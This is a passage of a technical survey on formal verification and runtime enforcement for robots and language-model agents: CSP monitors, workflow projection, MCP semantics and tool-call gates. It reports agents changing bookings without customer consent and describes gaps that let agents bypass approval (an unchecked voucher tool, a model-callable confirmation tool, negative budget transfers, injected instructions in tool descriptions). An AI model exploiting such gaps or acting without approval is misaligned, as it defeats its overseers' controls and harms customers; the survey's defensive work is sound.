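For decades, engineers serviced the inside of the Joint European Torus, a nuclear fusion reactor in England, with remote-controlled arms called MASCOT. An operator moves one pair of arms, and a second pair inside the reactor copies the movements. A planned upgrade adds an autonomous mode, in which the arms inside the reactor move by themselves. The operator's pair then copies those movements and could strike the operator, so the safety design halves the speed limit in this mode. A foot pedal switches the system to hands-on mode.

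Luckcuck (2020), in *Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP*, turned the English safety design into a CSP model with 321 states. Checking it revealed a deadlock between the component that watches the speed and the component that controls the mode:

1. In autonomous mode, the speed component receives an unsafe speed and prepares to put the system into a safe state.
2. Before it does so, the operator presses the pedal, and the mode component starts to switch to hands-on mode.
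3. The speed component now waits for the mode component to join it in entering the safe state, while the mode component waits for the speed component to join it in changing mode.

The design didn't specify which component took precedence. As a result, the speed limit could double after an unsafe reading but before the system had reacted to it. The MASCOT engineers confirmed that this was wrong and that the speed component should come first. Someone reading the document could easily miss the problem, because each component's description makes sense on its own.

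### Turning the model into a monitor

A model that has passed its checks can be reused while the system runs. Varanus, a tool Luckcuck introduced in the MASCOT study, compares the system's events with the CSP model's traces. The upgraded arms didn't exist yet, so the tests used traces based on old logs and conversations with the engineers.

The first version of Varanus was too slow to monitor a running system. It sent the entire trace to FDR again after every event, so a scenario with 193 events took 6.8 seconds. Checking the same scenario once, as a finished log, took 0.15 seconds.

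Luckcuck, Ferrando and Faruq (2025), in *Varanus*, describe a version that avoids this repetition. It explores the model once, builds a labelled transition system and then keeps track of the current state. Each new event takes one step:

| New event | Strict mode | Permissive mode |
|---|---|---|
| The current state allows it | Move to the next state | Move to the next state |
| It is in the model's alphabet, but the current state doesn't allow it | Reject | Reject |
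| It isn't in the model's alphabet | Reject | Ignore it and stay in the same state |

In strict mode, the monitor treats the model as a complete description of what the system should do, while in permissive mode it treats the model as partial. A permissive monitor would ignore the new `pay_by_voucher` tool described earlier, so the refund agent could issue vouchers without approval. A strict monitor would reject it, but would also reject harmless events that the model leaves out, such as sending a greeting. In either mode, someone has to map the system's event names to the model's.

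The model must be finite, because Varanus explores all its states in advance. It must also be deterministic, meaning that after any given trace it can't sometimes accept and sometimes refuse the same event. The refund rule from the previous section meets this condition. The model of the agent and the employee together doesn't, because the employee's internal choice lets the system either accept or refuse `approve` after a request. Replacing the internal choice with an external one easily fixes this. The set of traces stays the same, and Varanus checks only traces.

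Missing log entries cause a more serious problem. If the log contains `verify`, `ask` and `pay` but not the employee's decision, the developer has to hide `approve` and `reject` in the model. After `verify, ask, pay`, the log doesn't show whether the employee approved the payment. Varanus detects that the model has become nondeterministic and stops before building a monitor. The developer should add the decision to the log.

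### The nuclear-store rover

Luckcuck and colleagues tested Varanus on a simulated rover that inspects five waypoints in a nuclear waste store. A sensor reports radiation as Green, Orange or Red. After an Orange or Red reading, the rover must return to waypoint 0, the entrance, and abort its mission:

```
ROVER_ABORT = move.0 -> mission_abort -> SKIP
```

The trace `mission_start, inspect.2, radiation_level.Green, move.2` is therefore acceptable. If the reading is Red instead, the monitor rejects `move.2`.

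The researchers recorded a run of 243 events in which all readings were Green, and the monitor accepted it. They then introduced three faults, one at a time: the rover continued after a Red reading, moved to waypoint 1 before the command to inspect it, and moved to waypoint 5 after a command to inspect waypoint 3. The monitor detected all three. It took about 0.4 milliseconds per event, and less than 4 milliseconds in artificial models with up to 10,000 states. These tests all used recorded or generated traces, because connecting the monitor to the running simulation was difficult.

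The printed model would probably cause false alarms in a live test. The simulated sensor reports radiation continuously, but `ROVER_ABORT` doesn't allow further readings. If the sensor sends another one before the rover moves to the entrance, the monitor will reject a rover that is behaving correctly. This problem couldn't appear in the recorded run because it contained no Orange or Red readings.

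### Predicting the outcome of a run

Varanus can reject an event only after it has happened. *Predictive Varanus*, which builds on the 2025 tool, uses the CSP model to work out which outcomes remain possible. After each event, it gives one of four verdicts on an LTL property:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Out of model | The CSP model doesn't allow the trace |
| Certain to hold | The property is true in every continuation that the model allows |
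| Certain to fail | The property is false in every continuation that the model allows |
| Undecided | The model allows continuations of both kinds |

Varanus supplies the first verdict. For the others, the tool translates the CSP model P into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads infinite sequences. A finished mission produces no more events, so the translation adds a loop labelled `skip` to each final state. The tool also builds one automaton for the property φ and another for its negation ¬φ. It then combines each with the model:

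A⁺ = P × φ and A⁻ = P × ¬φ

In each product, the two parts read each event together. A⁺ accepts exactly the runs of the model that satisfy the property, and A⁻ accepts those that violate it. After each event, the tool updates the states that each product could be in and looks for an accepting continuation from them. The property is certain to fail if A⁺ has none, and certain to hold if A⁻ has none. If both have one, the verdict is undecided.

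One property of the rover is that the mission eventually completes, written F `mission_complete`. The property's automaton starts in a waiting state, moves to a second state when `mission_complete` happens, and accepts only runs that reach the second state.

After `mission_start, inspect.2`, the rover may still complete its mission, or it may meet high radiation and abort. Both products have an accepting continuation, so the verdict is undecided. If the next event is `radiation_level.Red`, the printed model allows only one future:

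`move.0, mission_abort, skip, skip, …`

On this sequence, the automaton for completion stays in its waiting state forever, so A⁺ has no accepting continuation. Completion is already impossible and an abort certain, although the rover hasn't yet turned back. An LTL monitor without a model couldn't rule out completion, because completion is a liveness property.

Both conclusions assume that the rover behaves as the model describes. If it drives on to another waypoint, the verdict changes to "out of model" and the predictions no longer apply. If its motor fails after the Red reading, the monitor may receive no further events. In that case, the trace still fits the model, but the "certain" abort never happens.

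The monitor would be able to predict success less often for a language-model agent. The agent may look up orders forever, so the property "the customer eventually gets an answer" remains undecided until the answer arrives. Failure is easier to predict. If the harness closes a case after an employee rejects the refund, the monitor can conclude immediately that the agent will not pay it.

### How early and how fast the predictions are

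*Predictive Varanus* reports 27 runs on the rover. The table shows the event at which the tool reached its verdict and the later event that the study used for comparison, which is the end of the mission:

| Run | Property | Verdict | Verdict at event | Mission ends at event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings Green | Mission completes | Holds | 25 | 25 |
| All readings Green | Rover visits all five waypoints | Holds | 17 | 25 |
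| Red reading | Mission completes | Fails | 9 | 11 |
| Red reading | An abort follows every Orange or Red reading | Holds | 10 | 11 |
| Orange reading | Mission completes | Fails | 13 | 15 |

An ordinary LTL monitor would also achieve the largest gain, eight events, without prediction. It would report at event 17 that the property is true, because the rover has then visited all five waypoints and nothing that happens next can change the result. Prediction gains only one or two events, because only two events remain after a dangerous reading. Whether that is useful depends on how long the events take and whether anyone can act in the meantime.

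The fourth row doesn't fit the printed model. In that model, every Orange or Red reading leads to an abort, so the property should be certain before the mission starts. The tested version probably allows more radiation readings before the rover turns back. An endless series of readings would then remain possible until `move.0` happens, which would delay the verdict to event 10. The extra readings would also remove the false alarms described above.

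Monitoring the rover took 1.84 milliseconds per event on average, of which the basic Varanus check took 0.19. The property about visiting all five waypoints took the longest to check, at 4.84 milliseconds, compared with about 0.3 for each of the others. Its automaton has to record which waypoints the rover has visited, and five waypoints give 32 combinations.

Larger models are much slower. The researchers generated artificial models in which the states are densely connected:

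| States in the model | Preparation | Varanus check per event | Prediction per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 s | 0.1 ms | 0.2 ms |
| 50 | 1.8 s | 0.3 ms | 7.6 ms |
| 100 | 25 s | 0.6 ms | 65 ms |
| 200 | 390–397 s | 1 ms | 702–757 ms |

Going from 100 to 200 states multiplied the preparation time by about 15 and the prediction time by about 11. Real models may take less time because they usually have far fewer transitions. The MASCOT model, for example, has 804 transitions for its 321 states. But the map-merging model, with 1.6 million states, is almost certainly too large for the current version of the tool.

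In a second set of artificial models, an event in the middle of the run settled the outcome, and a fixed series of events followed before the outcome became visible. The tool always reached its verdict at the deciding event. With 20 events in the fixed series, the verdict came 21 events before the outcome was visible. This confirms that the method works as designed, but the researchers chose the length of the series themselves, so the result doesn't show how much warning the tool would give on a real robot.

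## Specifying how language-model agents talk to tools and to each other

The map-merging agents needed a priority rule so that two leaders would not wait for each other. Language-model agents also deadlock this way, mostly when they act at the same time. In *DPBench*, four of the six agents tested had no deadlocks when they took turns. Concurrent programs have long avoided deadlocks by making every participant claim resources in the same fixed order, or by having one participant reverse its order.

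Agents can also receive messages in an order their designers didn't expect, or disagree about which branch of a task they are on. Suppose an employee rejects a refund and closes the case without telling the payment agent. The payment agent can't distinguish a rejection from a slow reply, so it keeps waiting.

One remedy is to look for deadlocks during the run. In *SyncPlan* (2026), a coordinator gives each agent a list of steps, which can include waiting for another agent. The software keeps a graph with an arrow from each waiting agent to the one it is waiting for, and the coordinator makes a new plan whenever the arrows form a cycle. But this check misses an agent waiting for a condition that never comes true, because that agent isn't part of a cycle.

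### Deriving each agent's program from one workflow

In the earlier example, the refund agent waited for an approval while the employee waited for a summary. They deadlocked because the developer wrote the two sides separately. If the developer writes the whole conversation as one global workflow, they have to put the summary either before or after the approval, and both sides get the same order. A program can then derive each participant's part from the workflow, a step called projection.

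Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, present a system of this kind called ZipperGen. It builds on message sequence charts, a standard type of diagram with a vertical line for each participant and arrows for messages. In ZipperGen's notation, part of the refund workflow might look like this:

```
msg Agent(case) -> Employee(case)
act Employee: (ok, amount) = decide(case)
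if ok @ Employee then {
    msg Employee(amount) -> Agent(amount)
    act Agent: receipt = pay(amount)
} else {
    act Agent: note = tell_customer(case)
}
```

Each `act` line is an opaque action. The workflow specifies the types of the action's inputs and outputs but not how the action works, so it can be a language-model call, a tool call or a human decision. Each branch and loop has one owner, and `@ Employee` means only the employee decides which branch to take.

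Projection goes through the workflow line by line. A message becomes a "send" in one program and a "receive" in another, and an action appears only in the program of the participant who performs it. At a branch or loop, the owner evaluates the condition and sends the outcome to every other participant who appears inside. These extra messages are called control messages. The refund agent's program becomes:

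```
send case to Employee
receive the control message from Employee
if it is true:   receive amount from Employee, then pay
if it is false:  tell the customer
```

The agent now learns of a rejection from a message and doesn't have to infer it from silence.

### Why control messages are necessary

Bollig and colleagues show with a small example that control messages are sometimes unavoidable. Participant A repeatedly tosses a coin, and B performs one step per toss:

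```
while heads @ A do {
    act A: heads = toss()
    act B: b = step()
} exit { }
```

Suppose `heads` starts as true and A tosses heads, heads, tails. The loop runs three times, so B must perform three steps. If the first toss had been tails, B should have stopped after one step. The workflow contains no message from A to B, so B has the same information after its first step in both cases. Any fixed rule for whether B continues is therefore wrong in at least one of them.

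With projection, A sends "true" before each toss and "false" when it leaves the loop. B performs a step for each "true" and stops at "false". In this run, B receives true, true, true, false. Messages queue in order, so A can finish all its tosses before B starts.

Control messages also prevent agents from handling messages in the wrong order. In another of the workflows, a planner sends its plan to an executor, but may send it to a human reviewer first. An orchestrator receives both the reviewer's critique and the executor's result, and is supposed to read the critique first. If the orchestrator handles whatever arrives first, a fast executor can deliver its result before the reviewer has opened the plan, and the run can no longer finish as the workflow prescribes. With projection, the planner tells the orchestrator whether a critique is coming. If so, the orchestrator leaves the result in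 its queue until it has read the critique.

However, this workflow lets the executor act before the review is finished. That may be fine for a draft report, but a refund workflow with the same structure would issue the refund before it was approved. Projection preserves the order the workflow specifies, so the developer still has to check the workflow against the refund rule.

### What the deadlock-freedom theorem covers

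Bollig and colleagues proved that the programs derived from any well-typed workflow are deadlock-free. "Well-typed" mainly means that receivers get the types of data they expect and that the owner of each decision has the data to make it. "Deadlock-free" means that every partial run can be extended to a complete run, in which all participants have finished and received all their messages.

The proof is difficult mainly because participants move from one part of a workflow to the next at different times. A key lemma shows that those who are behind can always finish the earlier part, whatever the others have started. The team also proved that, apart from the control messages, the complete runs of the derived programs are exactly the runs that the workflow describes. They checked all the proofs in Lean 4. The proofs cover the mathematical definitions, which the Python implementation closely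 follows, but not the Python code.

The theorem does not guarantee that a run will finish. It assumes that every action returns a result, that every loop ends, and that each loop condition could be true or false. A workflow therefore counts as deadlock-free even if a loop condition is always true or a call to a language model never returns. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work, and they do not claim that every scheduler will give each participant a turn.

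The theorem also does not cover whether the answers are right. In one example, two language models compare their diagnoses of a patient until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. They can agree on the wrong diagnosis without breaking any guarantee.

A small experiment shows how far the two kinds of correctness can diverge. Language models had to write ZipperGen workflows that divided the calculation (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − x) among three workers. If x was 3, the division was impossible, and the whole result was supposed to be 0. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run to write a workflow that passed the automatic checks:

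| Model | Passed on first attempt | Passed within eight attempts | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |

GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models never wrote a workflow that passed the checks. GPT-4.1 was best at writing valid workflows, but four of its workflows returned −10 because they replaced only the impossible division with 0. Current models would probably do better, but a workflow that passes the checks can still compute the wrong result.

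### Projection compared with composing processes

Session types are an older approach that can also use projection. A session type lists, in order, the messages that a program may send and receive on a connection, and a compiler can check the program against it. *Concordat* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. A harness can enforce a protocol on a single agent by withholding tools. With several participants, the standard form of projection fails if a participant has to act differently depending on which branch is taken but isn't told which one it is. ZipperGen avoids this by informing every participant that appears in either branch, but this requires extra messages.

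With CSP, the developer works in the opposite direction, combining separately written processes and then searching for faults. Agenticraft's *Modeling Agent Coordination with CSP*, a tutorial for a Python library, does this with agents that propose, vote and decide. The agents share all three events, so they move in lockstep, which keeps the state graph small. The tutorial then adds a timeout, after which an agent uses a cached value. The new version can do something the original couldn't, so it may fail a refinement check against the original, and the developer has to decide whether the change is acceptable. The tutorial also ends the fallback with `Stop` where it should use `Skip`, a mistake that a deadlock check should expose.

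Composition works better when the developer can't rewrite every part. To include an existing payment service, for example, the developer only needs an accurate model of it. CSP can also describe a customer who may cancel at any moment, or agents that are meant to run forever. In ZipperGen, by contrast, one participant makes each decision at a fixed point in the workflow, and every participant has to run the program derived for it.

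In return, projection needs no search. With n participants, the derived programs together are less than 3n times as long as the workflow, and the theorem holds for all data values. A CSP checker has to explore a state graph that can grow with every added agent, as it did with the fourth agent in the map-merging study. If the checker finds a deadlock, the developer has to redesign the processes and check them again.

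### A process calculus for the Model Context Protocol

Agents also need an agreed way to communicate with tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, is a common standard. Its main software libraries get almost half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server publishes each tool's name, description and input format, and the harness sends the model's calls to it.

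Schlapbach (2026), in *Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols*, compares MCP with schema-guided dialogue, a research framework in which a dialogue system reads descriptions of services while it runs. Schlapbach describes both in the π-calculus, a relative of CSP in which processes can also send one another new channels. In schema-guided dialogue, a service offers intents, such as booking a flight. An intent has a name n, a description d, required inputs R, optional inputs O and a flag t. The flag is true if the action needs the user's approval. Schlapbach's mapping Φ turns an intent into an MCP tool:

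Φ(Intent⟨n, d, R, O, t⟩) = Tool⟨n, d, schema(R, O)⟩

The flag t has no counterpart on the right.

Schlapbach's main theorem is that each dialogue process and its MCP translation are strongly bisimilar. This means that each can match every single step of the other with one corresponding step, and that the two resulting processes can again match each other. An internal step, τ, counts as a step too. The printed rules don't satisfy this definition:

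| Step | Intent | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent invokes it with all required inputs | The agent calls it with the same inputs |
| 2 | It executes | It validates the inputs (τ) |
| 3 | | It executes |

After step 1, the intent can execute immediately, but the tool can only validate. Schlapbach's definition lets τ correspond to collecting an input from the user, but not to executing. The intent and the tool therefore stop matching after the first call, and the theorem is false as stated.

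Weak bisimulation is a more lenient equivalence that lets either side take internal steps before or after a visible one. It would allow the extra validation step, but two other differences would remain. One is that the intent checks only that the required inputs are present, while the tool also checks their types and permitted values. If a flight tool accepts only Zurich, New York and London as origins, the intent will execute when the origin is Paris, but the tool will return an error. Adding the missing checks to the intent would remove this difference.

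The other difference, which matters more for safety, is that an intent with t set to true can execute only with approval, whereas the rule for tools has no such condition. Schlapbach also proves that Φ loses this flag. That is hard to reconcile with the main theorem, because a mapping that drops the flag can preserve behaviour only if the flag doesn't affect what an intent can do.

Schlapbach then proposes MCP+, which adds fields to each tool for its side effects, required approval, known errors, a short summary and dependencies on other tools. The dependencies could help with verification. For example, if a payment tool declared that a balance check must come first, a harness could turn this into a "before" rule. But the claimed one-to-one correspondence between MCP+ and schema-guided dialogue also fails, because a tool with the side effect "delete" becomes an intent with t set to true,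 which translates back into a tool with the side effect "write".

Another theorem is supposed to show that a malicious tool description can't give the agent instructions if the system treats descriptions as plain text and never runs them as code, but a language model can still read the text and follow instructions in it. Schlapbach's proofs are all pen-and-paper, and the paper recommends formalizing them in a proof assistant. Formalizing them would probably have exposed the faulty steps, which is a good reason to trust ZipperGen's theorem more.

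### Whether the protocol marks actions that need approval

MCP has had optional hints about side effects since March 2025, according to a post from Model Context Protocol (2026). Schlapbach therefore goes too far in concluding, a year later, that MCP has no machine-readable flag for actions that need approval. `readOnlyHint` indicates whether a tool leaves its environment unchanged, and `destructiveHint` indicates whether its changes are destructive. If a server omits the hints, the harness should assume that the tool makes destructive changes, but not every harness does.

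The protocol has no mark that a harness can rely on to identify tools that need approval. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires the harness to distrust hints about a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a deletion tool as read-only. It recommends, but doesn't require, that a person be able to refuse any call. Even accurate hints don't always show which tools need approval. A refund adds a payment and destroys nothing, so an honest server could mark it as non-destructive even though the shop requires approval for it. The shop should therefore keep its own list of tools that need approval and enforce it in the harness.

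The current version, from July 2026, also lets a server answer a call by asking for more input, such as a confirmation. The harness then repeats the call with the answer attached. A payment server can use this to withhold a payment until it is confirmed, but the server can't easily tell whether a person or a program confirmed it. In the roadmap of the Model Context Protocol (2026), proof that a person is present is only a topic under discussion. The next version is due in March 2027.

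Formal models of such standards also go out of date. Schlapbach modelled the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, in which each session began with an exchange of capabilities. The protocol has since removed this exchange, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so one term of the calculus describes a step that no longer exists.

### Declarative protocols and Google's checkout standard

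A ZipperGen workflow fixes the order of each participant's steps. A declarative protocol instead specifies what information each action needs and who may supply it, and it allows any order that meets these conditions. Christie, Singh and Chopra, in *Strabo*, applied this approach to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard for shopping by AI agents. They rewrote its checkout procedure in a declarative language called Langshaw:

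| Action | Performed by | Possible only after | New information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Customer's agent | | Items, buyer |
| Created | Merchant | Create | Session number, total price |
| Failed | Merchant | Create | Reason |
| Complete | Customer's agent | Created | Payment data |
| Completed | Merchant | Complete | Order |
| Cancel | Customer's agent | Created | |

Other rules forbid a session from including both Created and Failed, or both Completed and Failed. Once an agent has supplied a piece of information, nobody can change it.

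Writing the protocol this way revealed several assumptions in Google's standard, even without running a checker. The most serious is that the customer's agent waits for a reply before it sends its next request. Suppose the agent changes an order from two shirts to one and then immediately confirms the purchase. If the network delays the change, the merchant processes the confirmation first and sells two shirts. In the Langshaw version, the agent can't update an order. It has to cancel the session and create a new one, so it is always clear what the customer is buying. However, the merchant can't tell a change from a real cancellation.

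Christie and colleagues also found a weakness in how Google's sample client guards against duplicate orders. Each request carries a key, and the merchant ignores a second request with the same key. This works if the network repeats a request unchanged. But the sample client generates a new key for every request, so if the agent's own code retries after a timeout, the merchant may place a second order.

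Their agent completed purchases with Google's reference merchant through a program that translates between the two protocols. As in the earlier menu design, the software offers the agent only the actions that are currently possible. The agent's printed code submits fixed sample data, so the test doesn't show how a language model would behave. The agent is 97 lines of code, compared with 915 for Google's sample client, but it also needs the 163-line translation program and a supporting library.

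The printed Langshaw protocol also has gaps. It lets the customer's agent send both Complete and Cancel, and which one takes effect depends on how the developer configures the server. A session counts as finished only after Completed or Failed, so a cancelled session never counts as finished. The merchant can't report that the customer's bank declined the card, because Failed can't follow Created.

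## Enforcing the rules at run time and what happens to the task

The CSP monitors on the robots could report a forbidden event only after it had happened. A gate sits between the agent and its tools, so it can stop a payment before it goes through. But the shop also wants its agent to finish legitimate refunds, and an agent whose call fails may give up, repeat the call or look for a way around the rule.

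### Which rules a gate can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) sets out the basic theory of gates that watch a program's steps and halt the program just before it breaks a rule. It models such a gate as a security automaton, which has a set of states (one or more of them initial), a set of input symbols, and a function δ that gives the possible next states for each state and symbol. The gate keeps track of the set Q′ of states that the automaton could be in. When the program is about to take step s, the gate replaces Q′ with the union of δ(q, s) over all q in Q′. If the new Q′ is empty, the gate halts the program.

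The earlier refund table becomes a security automaton if we delete state X (rule violated). State V (verified, no unused approval) then has no transition for "pay", so the gate ends the run before the payment.

Schneider showed that these gates can enforce only safety properties. A gate checks each run on its own, so it can't enforce a rule that compares runs, such as a ban on replies that depend on another customer's data. It can't take later events into account, so it must stop a run as soon as the run breaks the rule, even if a later event would have repaired the violation. And it can reject a run only after finitely many steps. Rules that fit all three limits are safety properties. A gate can therefore prevent an unapproved refund but can't make the agent pay an approved one.

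A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce every safety property. "An answer within five days" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the agent is halted. The monitor can enforce "an answer within 50 steps" in a narrow sense, because a halted agent never takes step 51, but the customer still gets no answer. For a real deadline, the harness needs a timer that passes the case to an employee.

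Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied gates that can do more than halt:

| Type of automaton | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Truncation | Halt the program |
| Suppression | Halt the program or drop single events |
| Insertion | Halt the program or add events |
| Edit | All of these |

A gate is judged on soundness and transparency. It is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. Soundness alone is of little use, because a gate that blocks everything is sound.

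Being able to add or drop events doesn't always let the gate enforce more rules. Ligatti and colleagues proved that the gate can still enforce only safety properties if the program can produce any sequence of events and the gate must pass each event of a permitted run straight through. When a run breaks a rule that a later event could repair, the gate must change the run at once, so it alters even runs that the program was about to repair.

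The powers do help if the gate may replace a run with an equivalent one. In one example, users must log in with authentication, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated login alone. The gate drops the unauthenticated login, so the rule is never broken. If an authenticated login follows, the result is the same as if both had gone through. A gate that can only halt the run has no correct response to the unauthenticated login.

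In the same way, a harness can insert a missing identity check before a payment if it can carry out the check itself. It can also insert a request for approval, but a person has to give the approval. Silently dropping a call is riskier for agents, because the model waits for a result and the run can deadlock, as it did with the CSP gate that only refused calls.

### Four responses to a forbidden call

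| Response | What happens if the model wants to pay too early | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The run ends | A customer with a valid claim gets nothing |
| Reject with a message | The call fails and the model reads the reason | The model may repeat the call or give up |
| Withhold the tool | The model's list of tools doesn't include payment | The harness must decide before it knows the amount or the order |
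| Constrain the output | The harness discards the call as the model writes it, and the model writes another | Fine control requires access to the model's internal probabilities |

According to Schneider, a gate that can either halt a program or notify it of the error can enforce no more rules than one that can only halt it. The choice among the four responses therefore mostly affects what happens to the task. Designers can also combine responses, for example by having a gate withhold the payment tool until an employee approves, then reject a payment whose amount is wrong.

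### Offering tools by state

*Concordat*, a Python library from October 2026, relies mainly on withholding. The developer writes the agent as a class, a template in code whose functions are the agent's tools, and labels each tool with the state in which it is legal and the states it can lead to. The library turns these labels into a protocol

P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ)

where S is a finite set of states, A a finite set of actions, s₀ the initial state and F the set of final states. For a state s and an action a, δ(s, a) is the set of states that can follow. One of the library's examples is a refund agent:

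| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Verify identity | Verified or denied |
| Verified | Propose refund | Awaiting approval |
| Awaiting approval | A person decides | Refunded or denied |

"Refunded" and "denied" are final. If an action has several possible next states, its result determines which one applies.

The library rejects a protocol unless it passes five checks. There must be a final state, final states must allow no actions, each permitted action must lead to a state, every state must be reachable from the start, and every state must have a path to a final state. As with the workflow graphs, the model may still never reach a final state.

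On each turn, the model receives only the tools that are legal in the current state. It may make only one call at a time, because if it sent two that are both legal now, the first could make the second illegal. If it calls any other tool, it gets an error and the tool's code doesn't run. The model can request an approval, but only a separate function supplied by the application can grant it. This avoids the weakness of the "action_confirmed" tool, which the model itself could call.

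When the library first ran with a real model, withholding a tool unexpectedly made the model stop relying on an earlier result from that tool. The prompt now explains that the available tools can change, and each tool result ends with a list of the actions currently allowed.

The library also gives each agent a budget of tokens and tool calls, and an agent that hands over work must give up part of its own budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing over work.

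### Checking a specialised agent against its parent

Programmers often create a specialised version of a class, called a subclass, which inherits the parent's functions and adds its own. A team could write a compliant refund agent and let other teams extend it, but a subclass might add a way to bypass the approval.

*Concordat* accepts a subclass only if it adds no new kinds of final state, keeps every human decision human, and passes a search of its runs. The search examines pairs (q, K), where q is a state of the subclass and K is the set of states the parent could be in after the same run:

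1. The search starts with both protocols in their initial states.
2. If the subclass takes one of the parent's actions, the search updates K by applying that action to the parent. If K becomes empty, the parent doesn't allow the action, and the subclass fails.
3. If the subclass takes an action of its own, K stays the same.
4. If the subclass enters a state that the parent also has, that state must be in K. The search then narrows K to that state.

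Suppose a subclass adds the tool "instant refund", which leads straight from "start" to "refunded". The search begins with K = {start}. The new tool leaves K unchanged, but "refunded" isn't in K, so the library rejects the subclass and prints the route the parent requires.

This resembles trace refinement in CSP with the new actions hidden, but the comparison of state names also catches the shortcut. Trace refinement alone would miss it, because hiding "instant refund" leaves the empty trace, which the parent permits.

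Relying on state names also leaves a gap. A subclass could add a tool called "send voucher" that is legal in "verified" and leads back to "verified". K is {verified} before and after, so the subclass passes under the published definition, although it can send vouchers without approval. The check protects the route to "refunded", but it can't detect that a new tool also gives away money.

### Airline customers who refuse to say yes

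*Concordat* reports a test on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The gate for this rule has two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the gate to "confirmed", and any other customer message moves it back to "chatting". The agent can look things up in both states but can change bookings only in "confirmed".

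When customers were cooperative, the agent without the gate made every change after a clear yes, so the gate had nothing to block. Over 50 tasks with Claude Haiku 5.5, the agents with and without the gate each passed 44. In a harder version, customers answered the first request for confirmation with a complaint such as "just do it and stop asking", and said yes only if the agent asked again.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
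|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Gated | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Gated | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The zeros were inevitable, because the gate and the measurement use the same test for "yes". They show that the software worked, but they don't show that the customers consented, because a reply such as "Yes, but not that one" would also open the gate. A single yes also unlocks every tool that changes bookings until the customer's next message, so the agent could describe one change and make another. The study recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use.

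The violations by the standard agent are better evidence. In 47 of the 49 flagged changes that were read, the customer had objected or confirmed nothing before the change. In the other two, the customer had said "go ahead".

The benchmark passes a task if the final database is correct and the customer got the required information, so it can miss unconfirmed changes. In the first Haiku run, where the study compared violations with benchmark scores, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks. A shop that tracks only completed refunds would miss such violations too.

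The gate had no statistically significant effect on the number of tasks passed. With Haiku, though, 11 of the 13 runs that only the standard agent passed ended with the gated agent transferring an uncooperative customer to a person. A later prompt added three sentences telling the agent not to treat pushback as a confirmation or a reason for a transfer. With this prompt and gpt-4.1, the gated agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent transferred 11. The model changed along with the prompt, so it is unclear how much the new sentences helped.

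### Checking a call as the model writes it

A state-based menu can't check an order number that the model hasn't written yet. Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025, checks the whole call, including its arguments. With a model whose internals are accessible, it works as follows:

1. The model writes the tool's name.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If one has the wrong type, such as text where a number belongs, the harness deletes it and the model tries again.
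3. Once the arguments are complete, the harness looks up the facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
4. It adds the call to the trace and asks a solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical formulas, whether any continuation of the trace satisfies the rules.
5. If there is one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the harness deletes the call back to the tool's name and the model writes another.

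After a fixed number of failures, the harness adds an error message to the conversation. The ordering rules apply only to complete calls, so "during generation" means just before execution.

Partial deletion needs token probabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outsiders, so for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the harness discards the whole reply and prompts the model again. In a test with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the model completed 42% of retail tasks with partial deletion and 37% with full re-prompting, and re-prompting produced about two-thirds more text. Neither method let through a call that broke the rules.

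The table shows the results for the two commercial models. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy throughout.

| Model and tasks | Runs that followed the policy without Agent-C | Tasks completed without Agent-C | Tasks completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
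| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Every run with Agent-C followed the policy, but Agent-C guarantees this only for the formal rules, which don't fully capture the policy. The attacks were a more independent test because the researchers listed the harmful sequences of calls by hand. In 17 retail tasks with a malicious customer, Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C broke the policy in 13 and completed the harmful sequence in 5, while with Agent-C it never completed the sequence.

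Without Agent-C, Sonnet broke the policy in 30% of airline runs, all of which counted as failures. Agent-C prevented every violation but raised the completion rate by only 1.5 percentage points. Most of that 30% evidently still failed, either because the agent couldn't recover from a rejected call or because it would have failed at the task anyway.

### When the gate is another language model

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion on the same benchmark. They used two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model played three roles through different prompts: a planner, an actor that proposed calls, and a verifier that approved or rejected them. In the version shown below, the verifier's prompt also included the policy.

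They measured the safe success rate, the share of runs that complete the task without any violation. For n runs,

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rewardᵢ · (1 − Violationᵢ)

where Rewardᵢ is 1 if run i completed its task and Violationᵢ is 1 if it broke the policy at least once.

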